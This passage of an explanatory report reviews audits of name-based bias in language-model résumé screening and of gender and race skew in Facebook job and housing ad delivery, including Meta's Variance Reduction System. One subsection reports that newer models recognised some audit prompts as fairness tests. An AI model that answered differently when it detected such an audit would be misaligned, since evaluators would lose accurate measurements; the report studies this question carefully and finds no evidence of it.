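| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 |

*The 95 percent interval includes zero.

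Nine of the thirteen newer models favoured Black-coded names and ten of twelve favoured women, though three of the smallest gaps (Gemini and Grok on race, Gemma on gender) could be due to chance because so many models were tested. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already reported "reverse bias" by gender in résumé scores. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024 that approved only a quarter of applications, had the largest gap. Its callback rates were about 28 percent for women and 22 percent for men. The resulting impact ratio of 0.79, which disadvantages men, is the only one in the audit below 0.8.

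Gao and colleagues think the reversal comes from alignment, the training in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text. This is plausible, but they did not compare any model before and after that training, and their evidence about 2023 comes from a single model. They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, which might suggest that one adjustment caused both preferences. However, the correlation across the thirteen models with figures for both race and gender is only about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero when GPT-3.5 is excluded.

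GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applications in the race test and 45 percent in the gender test, even though the prompt was the same. Nothing in the design explains the difference, so something besides the names may have changed between the two runs.

Names may also affect individual answers when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs, or 12 percent, favouring the white-coded name in 1,382 and the Black-coded one in 1,421. That nearly even split is fair when averaged over a whole group, but a different name might have changed the answer for an individual applicant. Some of these differences are probably noise, because language models can answer the same question differently even at settings meant to prevent it. The audit did not measure how often that happened.

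### Rankings

The early findings that made this subject well known came from tests in which models ranked applicants, mostly to the disadvantage of Black applicants. In March 2024 three Bloomberg reporters, Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti, published a test in which GPT-3.5 ranked eight nearly identical résumés, with names suggesting a man and a woman from each of four racial or ethnic groups. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes their conclusion that some of the gaps would fail benchmarks for job discrimination. For a software engineering job, GPT put Black women first 11 percent of the time, 36 percent less often than the most favoured group, an impact ratio of 0.64. The favoured group varied by job, and for a human-resources post GPT was nearly twice as likely to put Hispanic women first as any group of men.

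A recruiting firm disputed this. Lerner, in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, pointed out that even an unbiased ranker would not put each of eight groups first exactly 125 times in 1,000, and that Bloomberg had not tested whether the gaps it found were larger than chance would produce. In her reanalysis, GPT-4's choices were consistent with chance for all four jobs, and GPT-3.5's were for all but financial analyst and human-resources specialist.

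The reanalysis weakens Bloomberg's case against GPT-4 and confirms half of its case against GPT-3.5, so the title of the reanalysis considerably overstates its findings. It also leaves the software job unresolved. If Black women came first 11 percent of the time and that was 36 percent below the best group, the best group came first about 17 percent of the time. A gap that wide would rarely occur by chance in 1,000 rankings, yet Lerner found no significant difference for that job.

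Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested another kind of ranking. Instead of answering questions, their models turn each résumé and job description into a list of numbers and rank highest the résumés whose numbers are closest to the job's, much as a search engine does. The researchers' own summary for Brookings, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, describes 27 tests across three models and nine occupations. The models favoured White-associated names in 85 percent of the tests and women's names in 11 percent. Black men did worst, losing in up to 100 percent of cases.

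These percentages count how often the models favoured a group, not by how much, so 85 percent does not mean that white applicants got 85 percent of the places. The results also depended on the length of the résumé and how common the name was. These models only match texts, so the findings are weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond when an employer asks it for a yes or no. They are more relevant to software that searches large databases of CVs, as Jobindex's does.

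### Scores and salaries

Results differ again when a model scores résumés one at a time. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for twenty entry-level jobs. The résumés combined work history, education and skills drawn at random from real distributions, with names assigned at random. Compared with white men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

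Even small differences in average score can affect who gets an interview. GPT-3.5 mostly gives scores in multiples of five, so an average gap of 0.30 on the 100-point scale could mean that 6 percent of Black men scored five points lower and the rest exactly the same. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35 percent of applicants would get an interview. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get one than comparable white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

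The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Their VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than white men.

This need not contradict the reversal on race that Gao and colleagues found, because their published race gaps combine men and women. In GPT-3.5's scores, the penalty for Black men and the advantage for Black women nearly cancelled out, so Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below white ones. Newer models could have the same pattern even if their pooled gap is near zero or slightly favours Black names.

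The two audits do conflict on gender, though. GPT-3.5 favoured women when it gave scores and men when it answered yes or no. The different question formats may explain this, but the audits also used different résumés, names and job descriptions. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two other audits, both of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening, and the other found none.

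In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave models from 2023 and 2024 the same 120 résumés and asked how qualified each person was, whether the model would hire them, and what it would pay. The models were about 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and they generally rated women as more qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay, though the difference was under 3 cents in the dollar with all industries combined.

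### Names, wording and other cues

In the most thorough study of pay, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models each estimated a salary for every version twice, once when told to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human-resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent ($756 to $2,715 a year).

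But the versions differed in pronouns and descriptions as well as names. In one example, the woman's résumé was for Mrs. Emily Walker, with she/her pronouns, and described her as understanding and a people manager. The man's was for Mr. Ryan Allen, with he/him pronouns, and described him as technical and a technical lead. Both listed the same jobs, education and skills. To separate the effect of names from that of wording, the researchers took 300 résumés and added versions that paired a man's name with the feminine wording and a woman's name with the masculine wording. The table gives the effects on estimated salary for four of the models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter.

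| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Masculine wording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

*Not statistically significant.

Wording accounted for about two-fifths of DeepSeek's gap, about two-thirds of Llama's and Mistral's, and all of GPT-4o-mini's. In the role of the senior expert, only Llama clearly raised its estimate for a man's name alone. Masculine wording raised every model's estimate in both roles.

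It is debatable how much of the wording effect is gender bias. The masculine phrases included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and a recruiter might reasonably expect someone with those titles to earn more. When both versions used the same leadership phrase, the gap remained positive in all ten panels but was statistically clear in only six. But men and women describe themselves differently on real résumés, which is why the classifiers that Parasurama and Sedoc trained could still tell them apart without names. A model that assigns higher pay to masculine wording would therefore disadvantage many real women even if it ignored their names.

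GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no audit, which changed only names, but estimated $899 more for the male versions here, which also differed in wording. When Keita and colleagues changed only the name, title and pronouns, GPT-4o-mini's estimate for men was, if anything, slightly lower, so the two results don't conflict.

The results on race are harder to interpret. Racial differences were common for GPT-3.5 and absent for Llama in the recruiter's role. The résumés also listed different affiliations for each group. When asked to identify the applicant's group, the models recognised the white versions as white only 8 percent of the time. The models are also dated, because GPT-3.5 has been retired and GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024.

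Bias can depend on the job advertisement as well as the résumé. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, stated each candidate's race or gender and varied the advertisement. They tested six small models that an employer can download and run on an ordinary computer. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" led the models to rate women as a weaker match than otherwise identical men, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the ratings of candidates who were not white. In the main gender comparison, the competitive advertisements were also for different jobs (for example, regional director rather than patient care coordinator), so the job title may explain part of the difference. The racial comparison kept the titles the same.

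An audit's findings can depend on its baseline. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with an otherwise identical one that had no name. One version of Gemini rated an underqualified applicant lower when the résumé had a Black, Hispanic or white name than when it had none. A version of Claude rated two well-qualified applicants higher when their résumés had such names. An audit that only compares Black names with white ones would miss these effects, because they move the ratings of all groups in the same direction.

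### When a model recognises the test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), posted in September, covers the newest models with a published audit. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the form of the question explains the conflicting results. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but disfavoured some of them when ranking applicants side by side. To look for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage, they sent 40,726 requests to five models: Kimi K3, Qwen3.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

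They used twelve basic profiles in each field and 40 full names, five for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in sets of four. Three fields, three kinds of question and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men) make 36 planned tests. Chance alone would make about two of these look significant at the usual threshold, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, none of the 36 gaps was statistically significant.

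For Black applicants to jobs, the results were these:

| Question | Gap relative to white applicants | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Rank among four | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The rating gap is in the same direction as in the charity benchmark but about half the size, and the researchers describe it as small but not zero. Their first ranking result was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity benchmark, so they collected more rankings. With the extra data, they could rule out an average penalty of more than 0.052 places in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

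They also added artificial disparities to the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. The method can therefore find large gaps reliably but not small ones.

The ranking experiment also included sets in which all four applications were identical except for the names, as they would be in a simple audit. The models declared a tie every time. Afterwards the researchers showed each model the request it had been given and asked what the request was for. The models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of possible purposes 100 percent of the time, and described the request as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time when answering in their own words.

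The models also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and labelled 89 percent of those sets as fairness tests, so the data do not support the conclusion that they suppressed a racial preference because they detected the test. The otherwise identical applications made the test recognisable, and the instructions allowed ties. A tie is also the correct answer when applications are identical. A transparent side-by-side test therefore can't show whether these models have a preference.

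The useful rankings therefore came from disguised sets, in which the four applications differed in quality. The researchers rotated the names so that each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When the models answered in their own words, they labelled only 2 percent of these sets as fairness tests. When given a list that included that answer, they chose it 70 percent of the time. But they also chose it for 74 percent of sets that contained no racial contrast, so the list itself evidently suggests the answer.

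The other audits, by Gao and colleagues and An and colleagues, showed models one application at a time, so it matters more for them whether models recognise a single application as a test. When answering in their own words, the newer models never described a single application as a fairness test. When given the list, they did so between 10 percent (Claude Sonnet 5) and 96 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. Recognition is therefore a weaker objection to one-at-a-time audits, but it can't be dismissed.

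The disguised rankings did show one preference, for the applicant listed first, who gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, this effect was about twice the largest racial or gender gap in the rankings (0.094 against 0.049), although the data cannot establish that it is really larger. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) also found that the order of two résumés significantly changed which one a model picked. List position is not itself related to race, but an employer could accidentally create a racial disparity, for instance by listing applicants alphabetically if surnames in one group tend to come late in the alphabet.

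Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake of their own. When they reworded the rating question, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points. For that part of the experiment, they had mistakenly assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 in the original test, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When they compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01. An audit's accuracy depends on how well its applications are matched, which readers of a published headline figure can seldom check.

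### Models and products in use now

The evidence suggests that an applicant's name has a small average effect on recent models that judge one application at a time. In models released since mid-2025, Gao and colleagues found gaps that were mostly about 1 percentage point or less and that favoured Black applicants and women more often than white applicants and men. Roy and colleagues tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job and found little or no bias by race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

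The audits still give conflicting evidence on whether there is a small preference for Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for yes-or-no decisions excludes an average advantage above 0.2 points, while nine models in the larger audit showed an advantage of 0.4 to 3.0 points. This may be because the audits tested mostly different models, but the number of profiles may also matter. With only twelve profiles, the smaller audit may have included few applicants close enough to the borderline for a name to change the decision.

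No résumé audit of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 seems to have appeared yet. The salary gaps were found in older models, and nobody has shown whether the newest ones share them. In both large audits of recent models, the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning where they could, but an employer might leave it on. When Vohra and Ravikiran switched it on for two models, the rating advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this was a small exploratory test.

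None of these experiments tested a commercial hiring product. A product may extract skills from the résumé before the model processes it, add the employer's criteria or combine the model's rating with other filters, and any of these could shrink or widen a gap. Prompts without realistic context may understate the problem. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context about the job produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Averages can also hide problems in particular jobs, as they did at pymetrics, and the yes-or-no audit reports no results by occupation.

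A paired audit also cannot detect disparate impact that comes from the contents of real résumés, because it gives both applicants the same contents. It also doesn't show whether the model can pick good candidates. Lerner tested this with GPT-4 on several thousand LinkedIn profiles of software engineers whose results in practice interviews her firm already knew. The model's scores could separate the engineers only into a group with a 45 percent chance of passing a technical interview and one with a 50 percent chance. The model also consistently overrated graduates of top schools and underrated everyone else. If fewer Black applicants attended such schools, they would lose interviews because of this, even if the model treated all names equally.

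## Who is shown advertisements for jobs and homes, and what have Meta and Google changed?

A résumé screen affects only people who apply, and people seldom apply for jobs or homes they haven't heard of. On Facebook, LinkedIn and Google, the advertiser and the platform both influence who sees an advertisement. The advertiser targets an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget is usually far too small to reach everyone in that audience, so the platform chooses which members see the advertisement. This choice, called ad delivery, can leave out women or Black users even when the advertiser's audience includes them.

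### How delivery works

On Facebook, delivery runs roughly as follows:

1. The advertiser supplies a headline, text and picture, describes an audience, sets a budget and picks an objective, such as the most views or the most clicks.
2. Someone in the audience opens Facebook, which gathers the advertisements whose audiences include that person.
3. For each advertisement, a model predicts how likely the person is to respond as the advertiser wants, for instance by clicking.
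4. Facebook bids on each advertiser's behalf and holds an auction. The advertisement with the highest total value wins. The formula, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, is the bid multiplied by the predicted response rate, plus a score for the advertisement's quality.
5. Facebook records whether the person responded and uses such records in later predictions.

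Suppose a haulage firm bids $5 a click to advertise for truck drivers in a city where equal numbers of men and women use Facebook equally often. The model predicts that 1.2 percent of men and 1.0 percent of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents in an auction to show it to a man and 5 cents in an auction to show it to a woman. If the best rival advertisement is equally likely to be worth any amount from 4 to 7 cents, the firm wins two-thirds of the auctions for men and one-third of those for women. Twice as many men as women see the advertisement, although the predicted click rate for men is only a fifth higher.

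Even with equal predictions, the audience could be uneven. If the advertisement is worth 5.5 cents for everyone but rivals pay a cent more to reach women, the firm wins half of the auctions for men and only one in six for women. Learning from clicks may not correct either skew, because the model gets less data about people who rarely see the advertisement.

### What happened to identical audiences on Facebook

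Both kinds of skew occur in practice. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook advertisements to find out how delivery varies when targeting stays the same. They ran the advertisements in each comparison at the same time, so that differences in who was online would affect them equally. For many tests they also built separate random audiences from lists of a million phone numbers each, which kept their own advertisements from bidding against one another.

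They first varied only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55 percent male at very low budgets and less than 45 percent male at high ones. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found that more men than women saw an advertisement for careers in science and technology, although women were more likely to click on it, and had suggested that advertisers pay more to reach women. The budget test supports that explanation. A small employer may therefore reach fewer women just because it spends less.

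In every later experiment, Ali and colleagues held the budget constant and changed the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75 percent male, and one about cosmetics reached an audience more than 90 percent female. When the advertisements had no headline, text or picture, their audiences were 48 and 40 percent male, respectively, so most of the difference came from their content. In further tests, the researchers found that the picture was the main cause.

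Users' reactions could have caused this, or Facebook's software could have classified the pictures in advance. To find out which, the researchers made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all adult users in the United States, the invisible masculine pictures reached an audience about 60 percent male, compared with about 45 percent for the feminine ones. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was almost certainly classifying the images automatically and predicting who would like them.

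Measuring race took more work, because Facebook reports viewers' gender and location but not their race. The researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to upload lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They then inferred each viewer's race from their location. About 10 percent of deliveries fell outside the chosen areas and could not be used to infer race.

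They advertised eleven kinds of job to one such audience, with five pictures for each job: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene with no people. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was more than 90 percent male and more than 70 percent white, while advertisements for janitors reached one that was more than 65 percent female and more than 75 percent Black. In the most extreme cases, advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85 percent female, and those for taxi jobs reached one that was 75 percent Black.

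The gender figures are more reliable than the racial ones. All the white voters in this audience came from the areas around Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and all the Black voters came from other areas, including Charlotte and Greensboro. If people near Wilmington were more interested in lumber jobs, the result would look like a difference between races. To address this risk in their housing test, Ali and colleagues ran each advertisement twice, swapping which race came from which area, but they did not do the same for jobs.

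The housing test advertised homes for sale and for rent, some cheap and some luxurious. Black users were an estimated 73 percent of the audience for luxury rentals and 51 percent of the audience for cheap houses for sale. The evidence of steering is that Facebook showed advertisements for some homes to a noticeably whiter audience than others, although the advertiser had treated them all alike. A mostly Black audience is not itself a sign of steering in this experiment, because an advertisement that merely linked to Google's home page, run at the same time, had an audience much like that for the luxury rentals. The researchers found little skew by gender for housing.

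The researchers placed these advertisements themselves, and the results don't establish how Facebook delivers housing or job advertisements in general. Facebook could also have a defence on jobs, because if more men than women in the audience had forestry experience, a model that selected for qualifications would show more lumber jobs to men.

### Similar jobs at different companies

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) later tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of real vacancies that needed much the same qualifications but came from employers with different proportions of men and women. For example, according to the figures they used, 98 percent of delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's were men, while more than half of those at the grocery service Instacart were women. If Facebook showed the Instacart vacancy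 to relatively more women, qualifications could not be the reason.

The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Imana and colleagues ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with neutral wording and a budget of $50 per advertisement. They asked both platforms to look for likely applicants, as most employers presumably would. They then repeated the test on Facebook, asking it to reach as many people as possible. The table gives the number of runs in which the audiences for the two employers differed significantly by gender.

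| Job | Employer with more women | Facebook, likely applicants | Facebook, most people | LinkedIn, likely applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Each time Facebook tried to show job ads to people likely to apply, the audience skewed the same way as the existing workforce. The skew was smaller when Facebook aimed to reach as many people as possible, but it did not disappear, so the advertiser's choice of objective explains only part of it.

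The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely to click on an Instacart vacancy than on a Domino's one, in which case Facebook's predictions could have been accurate. That would explain the skew but not make it lawful, because American law lets employers favour applicants for qualifications the job requires, and liking a brand is not one. Imana and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear whether employment law covers the platform as well as the employer.

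LinkedIn's result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' gender, so the researchers targeted men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, and inferred gender from the county. LinkedIn hides the county when very few people there see an advertisement, so 31 to 44 percent of views could not be classified in the runs with published counts. In one of those runs, women were 54 percent of classified viewers for Instacart and 49 percent for Domino's. That gap is in the expected direction, but with so few views, only a gap of more than about 6.5 points would have been significant, so the test could have missed a modest skew. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of LinkedIn's one significant result, and it covers only advertisements, not the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates on LinkedIn.

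### The Dutch and French decisions

In Europe, the complaints came from Global Witness, a campaign group that placed real job advertisements on Facebook without choosing an audience by gender. In its British test, the group reported that men were 96 percent of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women were 95 percent of those who saw one for nursery nurses. Men were also 75 percent of those who saw the advertisement for pilots, and women were 77 percent of those who saw the one for psychologists. The group ran similar tests in other countries in 2022 and 2023, including France and the Netherlands. Across those tests, men were 90.9 percent of the people who saw advertisements for typically male jobs, and women were 78.6 percent of those who saw advertisements for typically female jobs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination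 in its advertising model*.

These tests did not control for qualifications, and more men than women have trained as mechanics. But under Dutch law they were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta, Facebook's parent company, had to rebut. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta had not done so and found prohibited indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. According to MediaLaws, Meta's Irish subsidiary had acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm and did not refute the argument that this could promote stereotypes. The institute said that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, Dotto (2025) reported for CNN in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. The decision rests on Dutch equal treatment law, which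 draws on European law, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, a Dutch law firm.

France's equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It said Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, a form of indirect sex discrimination, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). The watchdog recommended that Meta make its job advertising non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. In NDTV's version of the story, a Meta spokesperson said, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options." Meta's report to the watchdog does not seem to have been made public.

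When Global Witness and its partners first filed their complaints in 2023, Meta answered that it restricts how employers can target job advertisements and does not let them select by gender. This did not address the complaints, which were about how Meta decides who sees an advertisement. Global Witness had not targeted by gender either. Real Women in Trucking, an American organisation of women truck drivers, raised the same issue in a December 2022 complaint to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, alleging that Facebook discriminates by age and gender in deciding who sees job advertisements. Meta declined to comment on that complaint to CNN, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks such cases.

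### Limits on targeting

The platforms changed ad targeting first, because reporters had found the most blatant discrimination there. In 2016 ProPublica placed a housing advertisement on Facebook that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook removed some targeting options. In 2019, to settle several lawsuits, it stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target by age, gender or ZIP code, and blocked detailed targeting options that appeared to relate to protected groups.

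Google announced similar limits in June 2020. It already barred advertisers from targeting people by race, religion and other sensitive traits. For housing, employment and credit ads, it said it would also bar targeting by gender, age, parental status, marital status and ZIP code, starting in the United States and Canada.

Imana and colleagues describe two earlier studies that raised concerns about advertisements on Google. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts set to female saw fewer advertisements related to high-paying jobs. Neither study could determine whether the cause was Google's algorithm, the advertisers or competition among advertisers. If the cause was how Google delivers advertisements, its 2020 limits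 on targeting would not change that.

Limits on targeting can make delivery matter more because, as Ali and colleagues point out, an advertiser who can no longer narrow the audience will choose a larger one, which leaves more of the selection to the platform. Advertisers could also still discriminate indirectly by giving Facebook a list of existing customers and having it find similar users. If the customers were mostly white, the new audience might be too. After the 2019 settlement, Facebook offered a restricted version for housing, jobs and credit, called Special Ad Audience, that did not use traits such as age and gender. An outside audit by Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted, presumably through proxies.

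### The housing case and the Variance Reduction System

In March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination through its delivery of advertisements as well as its targeting tools. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence about its delivery system. Ali and colleagues published their experiments on that system within days.

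The case passed to the Justice Department, which filed a lawsuit against Meta on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day. No court ruled on whether Meta had broken the law. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing, to offer housing advertisers no targeting options related to protected traits, and to pay a civil penalty of $115,054. The penalty was the legal maximum, according to the Justice Department, but a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, Meta had to build a system to reduce disparities in the delivery of housing advertisements. The two sides agreed on numerical targets for the system on 9 January 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

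Meta named it the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Its baseline for each advertisement is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. VRS calculates each group's share of all advertising views in that audience, so people who use Facebook a lot count for more. In practice, it uses a sample of about 6,000 people.

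Once the advertisement is running, VRS periodically compares those shares with each group's share of the views the advertisement has received. Gender comes from users' own profiles. Meta doesn't ask for race, so it estimates the probability that someone is Black, Hispanic, white or of another race from their surname and ZIP code. It also adds random noise to the measurements to protect privacy. The gap between the two sets of shares is the variance:

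variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

The variance is the fraction of views that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline. Suppose the eligible audience is 15 percent Black, 20 percent Hispanic, 55 percent white and 10 percent other, but these groups have received 9, 17, 64 and 10 percent of the views so far. The differences are 6, 3, 9 and 0 points, which add up to 18. The variance is half of that, or 9 percent.

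If an advertisement has reached too few women, for example, VRS then raises the bid in some auctions and lowers it in others, so that more of the next viewers are likely to be women. The model that chooses between raising and lowering receives the latest measurement of variance and a string of numbers that summarises the person, but not the person's gender or race. Those numbers must carry some information about race and gender, or the adjustments could not work, so VRS in effect uses proxies to undo a skew that proxies may have caused. VRS then measures the variance again and repeats the process.

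The settlement set a minimum share of housing advertisements that must stay within a variance of 10 percent and within 5 percent. The targets are higher for advertisements with more views:

| Variance | At least 300 views | At least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% or less | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 61.0% |

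These targets still allow considerable disparities. The advertisement in the example above is within the 10 percent limit, even though Black users got 40 percent fewer views than would match their share of the audience. About one in five housing advertisements can also exceed the limit for race by any amount.

Every four months, the consultancy Guidehouse checks whether Meta has met the targets. Meta pays for the reviews, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice of reviewer. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies. It has no access to Meta's internal data and places no test advertisements, so it can check Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the underlying counts.

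### What an outside test found

The 2025 evaluation by Imana and colleagues was the first independent test of VRS on real advertisements. They needed to run the same advertisement with VRS on and off, but Meta may reject undeclared housing advertisements. They therefore used advertisements for other things, including a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance, and ran each once declared as housing, which turned VRS on, and once undeclared. They ran 36 pairs on audiences of North Carolina voters balanced by race and gender, and spent $20 on each advertisement.

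VRS met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs of advertisements used to measure variance by race, it was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with the system. In 15 of those pairs, VRS brought the variance below 5 percent. Variance by gender needed less correction, since it was within 5 percent for 15 of 18 advertisements even without VRS.

The size of this success is a little uncertain because the researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the advertisements that ran with VRS on, which almost guarantees that those advertisements look close to the baseline. But VRS clearly changed who saw the advertisements. The audience for the hair product, which the researchers expected to skew towards Black women, was 60 to 65 percent Black without VRS and 43 to 44 percent with it.

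Advertisements with VRS on, however, reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 percent more. Because each budget was fixed, these figures largely measure the same effect. For the hair product, both groups being compared lost viewers in four of six pairs. A landlord would thus reach fewer people for the same money, and the group that had been missing out might get a larger share of the audience without more of its members seeing the advertisement. The two versions in each pair had to run on different random audiences so that they would not bid against each other, and competition from other advertisers may have differed between those audiences. With 36 pairs, that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

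Imana and colleagues argue that the loss comes from Meta's design and is avoidable. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. In the vast majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign under VRS. Landlords couldn't do this, because Meta no longer allows housing advertisers to target by race or gender. Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes, but splitting a budget by race might raise the legal problem of disparate treatment more directly than VRS does.

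Some of the evaluation's criticisms concern the settlement itself, which counts views rather than people. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times therefore has no variance by gender. The settlement also gives small and large advertisements equal weight. The researchers had no comparable data on housing, so they illustrated this problem with political advertisements on Meta in 2024, the largest 19 percent of which received 79 percent of the views. Meta could in theory meet the 81 percent target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Nobody has shown that it does so, and the reviewer does not check for it.

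The settlement doesn't cover job advertisements, but Meta voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit, where the results were much worse. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair-product advertisement as one for employment or credit, the audience was 55 to 60 percent Black, close to the share without VRS and well above the 43 to 44 percent when it was declared as housing. This is weak evidence, because they tested only one advertisement, which wasn't for a job, on three audiences. Meta has no legal duty to meet any target for job advertisements and has not published one. The strongest correction therefore applied to American housing advertisements, although the best evidence of gender bias and both European decisions concerned job advertisements.

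### After June 2026

The Justice Department said court oversight of VRS was due to last until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department seems to have announced whether the system is still running or whether Meta still aims for the same targets. Before the settlement ended, Meta had been expanding VRS and planned to add insurance and other financial products from early 2025. But the legal pressure has eased, because the Justice Department now takes a much narrower view of disparate impact. An outsider could find out without Meta's help by repeating the 36 paired advertisements, which would cost $1,440 at the same budgets.

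## Do tenant-screening and mortgage models disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants?

American mortgage lenders must report their applicants' race and the outcome of each application to the government, so researchers have millions of decisions to study. Tenant-screening companies publish no comparable data, and much of the public evidence about their products comes from two lawsuits.

### What goes into a tenant-screening score

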